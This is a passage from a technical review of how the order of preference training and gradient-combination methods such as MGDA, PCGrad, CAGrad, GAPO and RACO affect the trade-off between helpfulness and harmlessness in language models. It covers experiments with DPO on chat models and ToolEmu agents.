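Bhandari and colleagues ran both orders, using DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA. Each stage trained against the model it started from, but they measured every reward margin against the original model. They also report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favours the chosen response more than the original did. An untrained model scores 50%. Both measures use existing responses, so they don't show what the model would write.

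On HH-RLHF, training on the second objective reduced performance on the first in both orders. After helpfulness training, the harmlessness margin fell by 23.6%, from 0.925 to 0.707, and harmlessness accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. After harmlessness training, the helpfulness margin fell by 68.8%, from 0.731 to 0.228, and helpfulness accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%. Both objectives stayed above their starting level.

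The results were different on PKU-SafeRLHF. When helpfulness was trained last, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.07 to 16.93 and harmlessness accuracy stayed at about 96%. When harmlessness was trained last, helpfulness accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%, even though the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23.

These percentages compare each model with an earlier version of itself, and they make the order seem to matter more than a comparison of the final models does. Bhandari and colleagues tested both objectives after the first stage, so their figures also show what each kind of training does to the original model. If a stage has the same effect whichever model it starts from, the two separate effects should add up to the final margin in either order. The table compares their sum with the final margin for each order.

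| Dataset | Objective measured | This objective only | Other objective only | Sum | Both, this one first | Both, this one last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.93 | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.73 | −0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.07 | 1.32 | 15.39 | 16.93 | 13.18 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.62 | 0.76 | 1.38 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
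| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.05 | −0.36 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.93 | −0.01 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.20 | 6.15 | 14.35 | 15.11 | 15.75 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.33 | 7.47 | 12.80 | 13.11 | 13.57 |

The sum is within about 28% of every final margin, and usually much closer. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin by about 0.5 whether it comes before or after helpfulness training. The 69% fall is therefore mostly due to harmlessness training itself rather than its order.

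The same is true of accuracy. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness accuracy reaches 67.3% with no harmlessness training. It falls to 57.4% if harmlessness training follows, and reaches only 58.7% if harmlessness training comes first. The drop is about the same in both orders, but it looks like forgetting when harmlessness is trained second and like poor learning when it is trained first.

Training on harmlessness first gave slightly better final scores on both goals in both safety datasets. On HH-RLHF, the final accuracies were 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness, compared with 59.7% and 55.4% when helpfulness came first. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they were 95.9% and 58.7%, compared with 95.4% and 57.4%. Each figure comes from one training run and 1,000 test pairs, so differences this small are weak evidence for choosing one order over the other.

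### Signal strength and compatibility

Bhandari and colleagues attribute the stability of harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF to its strong training signal. Many of the dataset's harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer, which makes them easy to learn.

A given loss looks smaller as a percentage of a large margin. On HelpSteer2, verbosity lost 0.27 points, or 7% of its margin, while coherence lost 0.21 points, or 22% of its margin. Helpfulness training lowered harmlessness by 0.36 points on HH-RLHF, which would have been under 3% of the margin on PKU-SafeRLHF.

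But signal strength can't explain why the harmlessness margin rose. Helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF raised even the original model's harmlessness accuracy, from 50% to 73.5%. The more helpful responses in that dataset were mostly benign, so the two stages were teaching some of the same behaviour. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training lowered harmlessness accuracy to 41.1%. The compatibility of the two datasets determines whether the earlier objective gains or loses, and the strength of that objective's signal determines how large the change looks relative to what the model had already learned.

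On UltraFeedback, the average honesty margin was already 7.5 after training on instruction following alone. If the honesty stage had kept the original reference, DPO would have given a pair with that margin a weight of about 0.0006, so honesty training would have had little effect. Resetting the reference returned every pair's weight to 0.5, and the honesty stage added another 6.1 points to the average margin. Some of the apparent transfer between these objectives therefore comes from training a second time on much the same preferences.

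### Which pairs change

An average can stay the same while many individual preferences change. For each held-out pair, Bhandari and colleagues also subtracted the rejected response's average log-probability per token from the chosen response's. They sorted the pairs into four equal groups by this difference after the first stage, then measured how much it changed in each group during the second.

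When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs with the smallest differences hardly changed. The quarter with the largest differences lost 0.093, more than twice as much as either middle quarter. A loss on these pairs does less damage to the model's ranking than the same loss on a close pair, because a clear preference can shrink without reversing. When helpfulness training came second, the changes almost balanced out, with 47.5% of harmlessness pairs improving and most of the rest getting worse.

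On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness training strengthened 72% of the harmlessness pairs, and the gains rose steadily from 0.032 in the lowest group to 0.151 in the highest. So the group that loses most in one dataset can gain most in another.

These groups don't show exactly which first-stage lessons survived. The per-token difference includes preferences that the original model already had, so the highest group may contain many pairs that the first stage barely affected. Some decline in that group is also likely by chance, since the researchers selected it for its high values. That selection can't explain the gains on PKU-SafeRLHF, because it would produce a decline.

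### Agents that use simulated tools

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied training order in models that take actions. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step requests in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Most of these requests are legitimate, so safety seldom requires a refusal. One user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Before Plaut's training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and overwrote an existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the new dose and changed nothing, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, but refusing to send firefighters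 to a burning building could itself be unsafe. An agent can get the top score for both by gathering information and then acting safely.

Plaut built DPO pairs from the attempts of 27 models and used them to train four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4 14B. He trained LoRA adapters on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on both at once. He repeated every run with three random splits of the tasks, each with 72 for training and 72 for testing. Two models did the scoring, and each trained agent was graded by the one that had not labelled its training data.

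He had expected to start with safe models and watch helpfulness training erode their safety. But the original models mostly acted at the first opportunity instead of checking what the user wanted, so he had to train them to be safe first. To measure how much of that training survived, he defined persistence as

$$\text{Persist}(S) = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

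where $S$ means safety training alone, $H$ means helpfulness training alone, and $S,H$ means safety followed by helpfulness. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage took nothing away, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had safety training. For Phi 4 at $\beta = 0.05$, the three safety scores were 2.39 for both stages, 1.55 for helpfulness alone and 2.66 for safety alone. Persistence was therefore $0.84/1.11$, or about 0.76.

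On average, 84% of the safety gains persisted after later helpfulness training, at both $\beta = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$. When safety was trained second, an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gains persisted at $\beta = 0.05$ and 4% at $\beta = 0.1$.

Judging by the raw scores, this asymmetry may have a simpler explanation. The table shows Plaut's results at $\beta = 0.05$, averaged over the four models and both graders.

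| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both at once | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Helpfulness training didn't raise average helpfulness in the original models, so there was little for safety training to override. Safety training had a large effect on both scores. If each stage just added its own effect, safety persistence would be close to 1 and helpfulness persistence close to 0, even if the order made no difference. The two orders end with similar scores, with safety first again slightly ahead on both.

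Plaut acknowledges that his helpfulness training may have been ineffective, although he doubts it. The original models had limited room to improve, since they already scored 2.22 out of 3. The safety-trained models did have room, having lost 0.73 points of helpfulness, but helpfulness training recovered only 0.14 points. This is better evidence of persistence than the formula alone provides. Plaut also points out that regularisation towards the safety-trained model can't be the whole explanation, because equally strong regularisation towards the original model hadn't prevented large changes during safety training.

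### One line for every kind of training

Across all the training runs, gains in safety went with losses in helpfulness. A straight line relating the two changes accounted for 77% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.77$). Training on both goals at once gave a result on the same line. But the fit may partly reflect two clusters, since helpfulness-only models stayed near their starting scores while every model with safety training became safer and less helpful.

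The tasks don't require this trade-off. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training examples, scored about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety, averaged over the two graders. Plaut suggests that joint training may have failed for lack of data. The joint dataset had only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the grader, while the single-goal datasets had over 10,000. He trained on the joint pairs for three epochs instead of one, which repeated the examples without adding new ones.

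The rule for choosing joint pairs may also have contributed. Plaut kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least 2 points. Each score runs from 0 to 3, so the chosen attempt had to be at least one point better on both criteria. All of these pairs were therefore reward-consistent in Xu and colleagues' sense, so label disagreement can't explain the failure.

The same rule excluded the most useful bad examples. A rejected attempt could average at most 1 point. A total refusal typically averages 1.5, and completing the task unsafely averages 1.5 to 2, so neither would normally qualify. Training therefore compared good attempts with ones that were poor on both criteria, but almost never with unsafe successes or needless refusals.

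### Why chat models lose more safety

In studies of chat models, later training often erodes safety. Plaut cites work by Qi and colleagues (2024) in which fine-tuning even on benign data weakened refusals. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with a Llama-3 chat model, helpfulness training cut the harmless rate from 90% to 57%.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) report similar damage in *OrthAlign*, where they used DPO to train a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness. When the helpfulness data came from HelpSteer2, the final model had a harmless rate of 51.9% on AdvBench. Huang and colleagues, whose model had the same starting scores, measured 90.4% after safety training alone and 30.0% after helpfulness training alone. With these figures, Plaut's formula gives a persistence of about 36%, far below his 84%. The comparison is rough because the truthfulness stage may have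 caused some of the loss.

One clear difference between the experiments is how much helpfulness training changed the model. In the chat experiment, helpfulness training alone raised the win rate from 50% to 68% and lowered the harmless rate from 47% to 30%. In Plaut's experiment, it changed neither score much. A stage that hardly affects the original model is less likely to undo earlier training.

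Safety also means different things on the two benchmarks. On AdvBench, it mostly means refusing, and training on helpful answers can make a model more willing to comply. In ToolEmu, a clarifying question can score 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, so helpfulness training is less likely to remove that behavior. Plaut suggests that a safety-trained agent may already be close to a local optimum for helpfulness. His two training stages also used the same 72 tasks, whereas chat experiments usually use different prompts for the two goals.

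Tool use is a less likely explanation. Plaut cites other studies of agents in which later training weakened safety, and those studies also defined safety as refusing harmful requests. An experiment that trained the same agents on both kinds of safety would separate the effect of the definition from that of the training data.

### Staged training against joint training

Bhandari and colleagues didn't train on both objectives at once, so their results don't show whether either order beats a mixture. Huang and colleagues compared sequential training with mixed training, using preference pairs they built from 16, 32 or 64 sampled responses per prompt. The table gives the harmless rate, followed by the win rate on ordinary instructions.

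| Responses sampled | Trained in stages (%) | Trained together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.8 / 39.6 | 99.5 / 54.4 |
| 32 | 97.9 / 34.4 | 99.6 / 53.0 |
| 64 | 97.5 / 46.4 | 99.4 / 54.3 |

Joint training gave win rates 8 to 19 points higher than staged training did, at about the same level of harmlessness. The staged models ended up less helpful than the model they started from. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, staging mainly harmed safety instead, so it doesn't consistently favour one goal. The choice of preference pairs probably matters here, because contrasting the best safe response with the worst unsafe one gives safety a strong signal.

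Training in stages worked best in a study of two kinds of refusal. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to decline questions they couldn't answer and requests they shouldn't answer. They used full-parameter supervised fine-tuning. They also used the safety data to train the models to answer harmless requests that look dangerous. The results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

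| Training | Maths accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Harmful requests refused on AdvBench (%) | Safe requests refused on XSTest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 21.4 | 26.4 |
| Knowledge only | 42.3 | 31.4 | 59.6 |
| Safety only | 50.3 | 64.8 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6 | 69.4 | 15.2 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3 | 95.4 | 74.8 |
| Both mixed | 52.3 | 70.8 | 16.0 |

The order of training strongly affected over-refusal, which ended up close to the level that the last stage produced by itself, or higher. Knowledge training taught the model to decline more often, and the harmless requests in the safety training data corrected the excess only when safety training came last. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern, refusing 66% and 84% of safe requests when knowledge training came last, but 18% and 32% when safety training did.

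Son and colleagues preferred training on knowledge first because the mixture, though it also kept over-refusal low, preserved less of the model's maths ability. Their result supports ending with data that teach the model to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but not necessarily with other kinds of safety data. A safety stage that contained only dangerous prompts and refusals could have made over-refusal worse.

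Training order can have no visible effect. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared DPO files labelled benign-first, harmful-first and interleaved on four models, and both reported scores varied by less than one point between files. But the labels describe the order of examples in the files, and training software often shuffles examples, so the models may not have seen the data in different orders.

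The best-controlled comparison comes from ordinary instruction tuning. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) compares models trained on two data sources, one after the other, in both orders, with identical examples and three random seeds. For one pair of sources, putting the more useful source last raised accuracy on the target task by 7.75 percentage points over a shuffled mixture. It beat the opposite order by 9.55 points with a learning rate that decayed across the run, and by 15.12 points with a constant one.

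A decaying learning rate makes the last block's updates smaller, which limits how much they can overwrite. Separate training stages usually restart the schedule, so the later stage gets large updates again. The researchers also tried to predict the effect of order from how much each source helped or hurt the other tasks. Their formula failed for five of the pairs they tested, so measuring transfer between two datasets may not be enough to choose an order.

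## Can the update be changed so that neither objective loses?

In the two-parameter example, the directions of fastest improvement are $(2, 0)$ for helpfulness and $(-3, 4)$ for harmlessness. Their sum, $(-1, 4)$, lowers helpfulness, even though steps such as $(1, 2)$ improve both. Several methods from multi-task learning look for such a step by recombining the gradients before each update. They can find one at almost any point short of the Pareto front, but the guarantee holds only for one small step with exact gradients. The evidence that these methods produce better language models after thousands of noisy steps is much weaker.

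### Three ways to combine two gradients

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012, considers every weighted average of the gradients and takes the shortest:

$$\min_{0\le a\le 1}\; \big\| a\, g_{\text{help}} + (1-a)\, g_{\text{harm}} \big\|^2 .$$

In the example, the squared length of the weighted average is $41a^2 - 62a + 25$, which is lowest at $a = 31/41$. This gives helpfulness a weight of 31/41 and harmlessness 10/41, so the step is $(0.78, 0.98)$. Its inner product with each gradient is 1.56, so both objectives gain $1.56\eta$. The gains are equal whenever both weights are positive, because the shortest average is then perpendicular to the difference between the gradients. Among all steps of the same length, this one makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible. If the shortest average is zero, the model is at a Pareto-critical point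 and the algorithm stops.

Projection, which Yu and colleagues introduced under the name PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone unless their inner product is negative. When they conflict, it removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. The helpfulness gradient becomes

$$(2, 0) - \tfrac{-6}{25}(-3, 4) = (1.28, 0.96),$$

and the harmlessness gradient becomes $(0, 4)$. Their sum is $(1.28, 4.96)$, which improves helpfulness by $2.56\eta$ and harmlessness by $16\eta$. With two gradients, each objective gains what its own gradient would have given it, multiplied by $1 - \cos^2\phi$, or 0.64 here.

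Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), by Bo Liu and colleagues (2021), searches all steps within a distance $c\,\|g_0\|$ of the average gradient $g_0$ and takes the one that maximizes the smaller of the two objectives' gains. In the example, $g_0$ is $(-0.5, 2)$, and $c = 0.4$ gives the step $(0.32, 2)$. If $c$ is below about 0.24, none of these steps improves helpfulness, so CAGrad only makes it fall less than the average gradient would.

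The table compares the three methods with the plain average. The last column rescales every step to length one.

| Method | Weight on helpfulness | Step | Gains (helpfulness / harmlessness) | Gains at length one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | (−0.50, 2.00) | −1.00 / 9.50 | −0.49 / 4.61 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.4$ | 0.65 | (0.32, 2.00) | 0.65 / 7.03 | 0.32 / 3.47 |
| PCGrad | 0.67 | (1.28, 4.96) | 2.56 / 16.00 | 0.50 / 3.12 |
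| MGDA | 0.76 | (0.78, 0.98) | 1.56 / 1.56 | 1.25 / 1.25 |

All of these steps are weighted sums of the same two gradients. Any fixed weight on helpfulness between 0.60 and 0.81 would also improve both objectives at this point. The methods differ from fixed weighting only in that they recompute the weights at every step, as the gradients change.

### Balancing the sizes of the gradients

MGDA gives most of the weight to the shorter gradient. This can be a mistake, because a gradient shrinks when its objective has little left to gain. As that gradient approaches zero, so does the whole update, and the other objective stops improving.

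To counter this, Li and colleagues divide each gradient by the $p$-th power of its length before applying MGDA. They call the method Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization (GAPO) and prove that each objective's gain is then proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$. Plain MGDA is the case $p = 0$. In the example, the ratio of the helpfulness gain to the harmlessness gain is 1:1 for plain MGDA, 2:5 for $p = 1$ and 4:25 for $p = 2$.

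With two objectives, GAPO at $p = 1$ scales both gradients to length one, so the shortest average always gives them equal weight. The update therefore follows the sum of the normalised gradients, whether or not they conflict, which gives the direction $(1, 2)$ in the example. At $p = 2$, the update has the same direction as PCGrad's when the two gradients conflict. In the example, PCGrad's gains of 2.56 and 16 are also in the ratio 4:25.

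Li and colleagues tested GAPO with PPO on a supervised fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. They trained on PKU-SafeRLHF and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF for both training and scoring. Fast RL, one of the baselines, adjusts the reward weights during training without comparing gradients.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2 |
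| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 79.8 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8 |
| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2 |

The model trained only on harmlessness was nearly perfectly safe but very unhelpful because it refused most prompts. GAPO avoided both extremes. GPT-4o also preferred GAPO (with $p = 1$) to Safe RLHF when judging responses to 129 ordinary prompts and 83 adversarial ones.

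The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative than it looks because the starting model already met the constraint, with an average cost of −1.78 against a limit of 0. Li and colleagues suspect that the weight on harmlessness fell quickly as a result. A stricter limit would have made the comparison fairer.

The rows for MGDA and GAPO are more useful. With exact gradients, all three versions would avoid a first-order loss on either objective, so the rise in harmlessness from 5.94 to 7.92 must come from rescaling. MGDA without rescaling did no better overall than Fast RL. On HH-RLHF prompts, Fast RL scored higher than MGDA without rescaling on both helpfulness (12.37 to 10.90) and harmlessness (8.54 to 8.22).

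(An equation in the paper's appendix applies GAPO's weights to the raw losses. At $p = 1$ that would be ordinary equal weighting, but the main text and the theorems describe the rescaled version.)

### Using the loss to judge progress

Normalising every gradient to length one has its own drawback, because it treats a nearly finished objective as if it were as urgent as one that has barely improved. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, instead divide each gradient by its current loss. They choose the weights $c_i$ that minimise

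$$\Big\| \sum_i c_i\, \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \Big\|,$$

with the weights non-negative and adding up to 1, and then apply them to the original gradients. The ratio of loss to gradient length is a rough estimate of an objective's distance from its optimum, assuming that its lowest possible loss is near zero. Objectives that seem further away get more weight.

Applying the weights to the original gradients removes the guarantee that the update improves every objective. In the two-parameter example, suppose the helpfulness loss is 0.3 and the harmlessness loss is 0.6. The weights are then 0.57 and 0.43, and the step is $(-0.15, 1.72)$, which reduces helpfulness by $0.31\eta$. This can't happen at the start of DPO training, because every loss begins at $\log 2$ and the method is then the same as MGDA. It becomes possible as the losses become unequal.

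Vári-Kakas and colleagues first tried the method on a two-parameter problem in which both losses reach their minimum at the same point but one has a much steeper valley. The method got within 0.01 of the minimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for MGDA with normalised gradients and 1,201 for equal fixed weights. Plain MGDA stalled in the valley, where the steeper loss was almost zero and took nearly all the weight. The problem shows why gradient sizes matter, but it involves no final trade-off because the two objectives share an optimum.

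Their language-model experiments used full-parameter DPO on Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The UltraFeedback data covered four objectives, none of which was harmlessness. GPT-4o compared each model's responses with the best-rated response in the dataset. The table shows wins minus losses for Gemma, in percentage points.

| Objective | Before training | Equal fixed weights | MGDA, normalised gradients | MGDA-Decoupled |
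|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 4.7 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Honesty | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.6 |
| Helpfulness | 17.7 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 19.4 |
| Truthfulness | 11.3 | 11.9 | 11.0 | 12.2 |

MGDA-Decoupled beat equal weights on all four objectives, but by at most 0.7 points. Normalised MGDA, which works on the same principle as GAPO, did worse than equal weights on all four. On Qwen, both MGDA versions beat equal weights on all four objectives, by 0.3 to 1.9 points. The significance tests compared each method with the untrained model, so they don't show that any method was better than fixed weights.

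Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives conflict more. Their four datasets contained many of the same response pairs, and some objectives, such as honesty and truthfulness, were closely related. They also set $\beta$ to 0.5 and note that a strong pull towards the reference model can make the gradients look more aligned. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether the method works for helpfulness and harmlessness.

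### Respecting the developer's weights

MGDA chooses its own balance, but a developer may care more about one objective. Li and colleagues allow for this with P-GAPO, which normalises the gradients and adds them with fixed weights $\lambda_i$. With two objectives, a step then changes objective $i$ by

$$\eta\,\|g_i\|\,(\lambda_i + \lambda_j \cos\phi).$$

If the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, the objective with the smaller weight loses whenever the cosine between the gradients is below −0.25. Choosing the weights lets the developer control the balance, but the update no longer guarantees that both objectives improve.

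P-GAPO did mostly better than ordinary fixed weights on the rewards when the helpfulness weight was 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse when it was 0.2 or 0.8. Both methods did clearly better than averaging the parameters of the two single-goal models.

Chen and colleagues adapted CAGrad to DPO in a method called Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives (RACO). Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the DPO gradient $g_i$ for each objective and the weighted sum $g_0 = \sum_i w_i g_i$, where the $w_i$ are the developer's weights.
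2. Find the correction weights $p_i$ that CAGrad would use to raise the smallest gain.
3. Cut any $p_i$ that is larger than $w_i$ down to $w_i$.
4. Combine the gradients with these clipped weights, rescale the result to length $c\,\|g_0\|$, and add it to $g_0$.

Clipping prevents the correction from shifting the update too far towards an objective that the developer considers unimportant. In the paper's two-prompt example, the objectives have weights of 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad gives the first objective a correction weight of 0.69, which clipping cuts to 0.05. The table gives the losses after 100 steps.

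| Method | First objective (weight 0.05) | Second objective (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Fixed weights | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The first CAGrad step improved both objectives, but the first clipped step raised the first objective's loss to 1.51, higher than the 1.47 from fixed weights. Clipping therefore removes some of the protection that CAGrad was designed to provide. Fixed weighting achieved the lowest weighted loss, as expected, since it minimises only that loss.

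### What RACO's theorems promise

Chen and colleagues prove that, with smooth losses and a small enough step size, any point that RACO converges to is both a critical point of the weighted loss and Pareto-critical. They also prove that every critical point of the weighted loss is Pareto-critical. Ordinary fixed weighting therefore meets the same standard, which makes the guarantee a weak one. RACO's bound on how fast the gradient shrinks contains a factor of $1/(1-c^2)$, which makes it 2.8 times looser at $c = 0.8$ than without any correction.

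A second theorem states that CAGrad with clipping guarantees a larger decrease in the weighted loss per step than CAGrad without it. This is because clipping turns the correction towards $g_0$. By this measure, the best correction would point exactly along $g_0$, which is fixed weighting with a longer step. The theorem therefore supports adding clipping to CAGrad, but it doesn't support choosing RACO over fixed weights.

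The paper acknowledges other limits. The proof assumes exact gradients, although training estimates them from small batches, and it doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality or good behaviour on new data.

### RACO in practice

The case for RACO therefore rests on experiments. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts, balancing quality against conciseness. They compared RACO with a fixed weighting of the DPO losses and with AMoPO, which adapts the weights during training. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, all three methods improved Llama's quality margin, but only RACO also improved conciseness. RACO also had the best trade-off curve for both models across five sets of weights.

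The safety experiments used instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, trained on BeaverTails. GPT-5.1 judged the responses and prioritized harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO beat the baselines in all eight comparisons, winning 53% to 77% of the time. With the instruction-tuned Gemma model and weights of 0.2 or 0.5, its win rates were only 46% to 49%. All the percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts in which ties count as half. With so few prompts, a win rate between about 39% and 61% is compatible with no difference.

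The weights did affect how the models declined. When a user asked for an explicit sex scene, the Qwen model trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence. The one trained with equal weights also declined but offered to write a romantic scene instead.

Chen and colleagues also tuned $c$ for each model family, from 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction-tuned models to 0.8 for the base models. The correction can make the update up to $1 + c$ times as long, so some of RACO's advantage could come from larger steps, unless the optimiser rescales them. A baseline with a separately tuned learning rate would show whether step size explains any of the advantage.

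### Protecting one objective

A developer who adds safety training to a finished assistant may only need to avoid damaging what it can already do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove from each safety gradient everything that lies along a few reference gradients. They compute these from small samples of data on helpfulness and truthfulness. If $u_1, \dots, u_M$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the reference gradients, the safety gradient becomes

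$$\tilde g = g - \sum_{j=1}^{M} \langle g, u_j\rangle\, u_j .$$

In the two-parameter example, with helpfulness as the only reference, the method turns the safety gradient $(-3, 4)$ into $(0, 4)$. Helpfulness stays the same to first order, and harmlessness gains $16\eta$ instead of $25\eta$. Unlike PCGrad, the method also removes any part of the safety gradient that would improve helpfulness. This setup is the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which protected safety while the model learned maths and code.

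Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows their DPO results on StrongREJECT (harmful requests), IFEval (following precise instructions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Higher scores are better on all three. The mixed runs added 10,000 general examples from UltraFeedback to the safety data.

| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | SimpleQA |
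|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.90 |
| Llama | DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 0.25 |
| Llama | DPO, mixed data | 57.3 | 64.5 | 2.59 |
| Llama | DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 3.05 |
| Qwen | None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.33 |
| Qwen | DPO | 63.6 | 63.2 | 1.57 |
| Qwen | DPO, mixed data | 46.9 | 62.9 | 3.29 |
| Qwen | DPO with projection | 72.6 | 63.4 | 3.35 |

On Llama, projection prevented most of the loss in instruction following but made the StrongREJECT result 12 points worse. Mixing in general data also preserved instruction following, but it almost eliminated the safety gain.

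On Qwen, projection improved safety as well, which the first-order theory can't explain. Projection shortens the safety gradient, so each small step should improve the safety loss by less. The optimiser's rescaling or differences in how the training generalised might explain the result, but the experiments don't isolate a cause.

Most of the paper's headline improvement comes from one benchmark, SimpleQA. For supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on Qwen, the paper reports that projection raised the average gain over the original model from 33.98% to 42.74%. That average is the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks. SimpleQA accuracy fell from 3.33% to 0.53% without projection and to 3.03% with it. Because the starting accuracy is so low, this difference of 2.5 percentage points accounts for about 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained in the average. The gain on IFEval, from 51.9 to 64.0,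 is better evidence that the method works.

### A poor place to stop

A method that never lets either objective fall can still end with a bad model. A point is Pareto-critical whenever one objective's gradient is zero, however badly the model does on the other. For example, if a model refuses everything and has reached the maximum harmlessness score, no small step can improve both objectives, so MGDA stops, even though almost any user would want a more helpful model.

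A rule that forbids any loss of harmlessness could similarly keep the bare refusal to the phishing request, even though the safe alternative is much more helpful, because that alternative scores lower on harmlessness.

P-GAPO and RACO let the developer weight the objectives, while RePO stops rewarding harmlessness once a response is safe. Both approaches require a judgment about what counts as an acceptable loss, and that judgment can't be derived from the geometry of the gradients.

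### Memory, time and noise

These methods need a separate gradient for each objective, while ordinary training needs only the gradient of the combined loss. For a model with $n$ parameters and $m$ objectives, that means storing $mn$ numbers. Li and colleagues avoid this with their last-layer shortcut, but their guarantee of improvement then doesn't cover the rest of the network.

Once the gradients are available, choosing the weights takes little computation because it requires only the inner products between the gradients. Chen and colleagues give a closed-form solution for two objectives, and Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the overhead negligible with four. The reference gradients that Sun and colleagues use add more overhead. They raised the time for supervised fine-tuning from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, though this was still less than the 4-plus hours needed when mixing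 in general data. Sun and colleagues also had to keep recomputing the reference gradients. In DPO on Qwen, using the initial gradients throughout left the SimpleQA score at 1.50%, no better than ordinary DPO, while recomputing them every five steps raised it to 3.35%.

Noise is harder to deal with because the batch gradients of two unrelated objectives will have a negative inner product about half the time by chance, and PCGrad will treat these cases as conflicts. This does little harm when the cosine is close to zero. At −0.007, one of the values that Bhandari and colleagues measured, projection reduces each objective's own gain by about 0.005%.

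Noise can also make projection ineffective when the objectives really conflict. Suppose two batches for the same objective typically have a cosine of 0.02. The gradient from one batch is then mostly noise, and removing the component along it eliminates only about 2% of the true opposition. Larger reference batches help, especially for helpfulness data, whose gradients vary more than refusal gradients do.

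### Tuned fixed weights

Studies of multi-task learning give reason to doubt that modifying the update is worthwhile. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin et al., 2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat specialised methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin et al., 2022) reported large experiments on language and vision tasks in which such methods gave no improvement beyond what conventional training could achieve.

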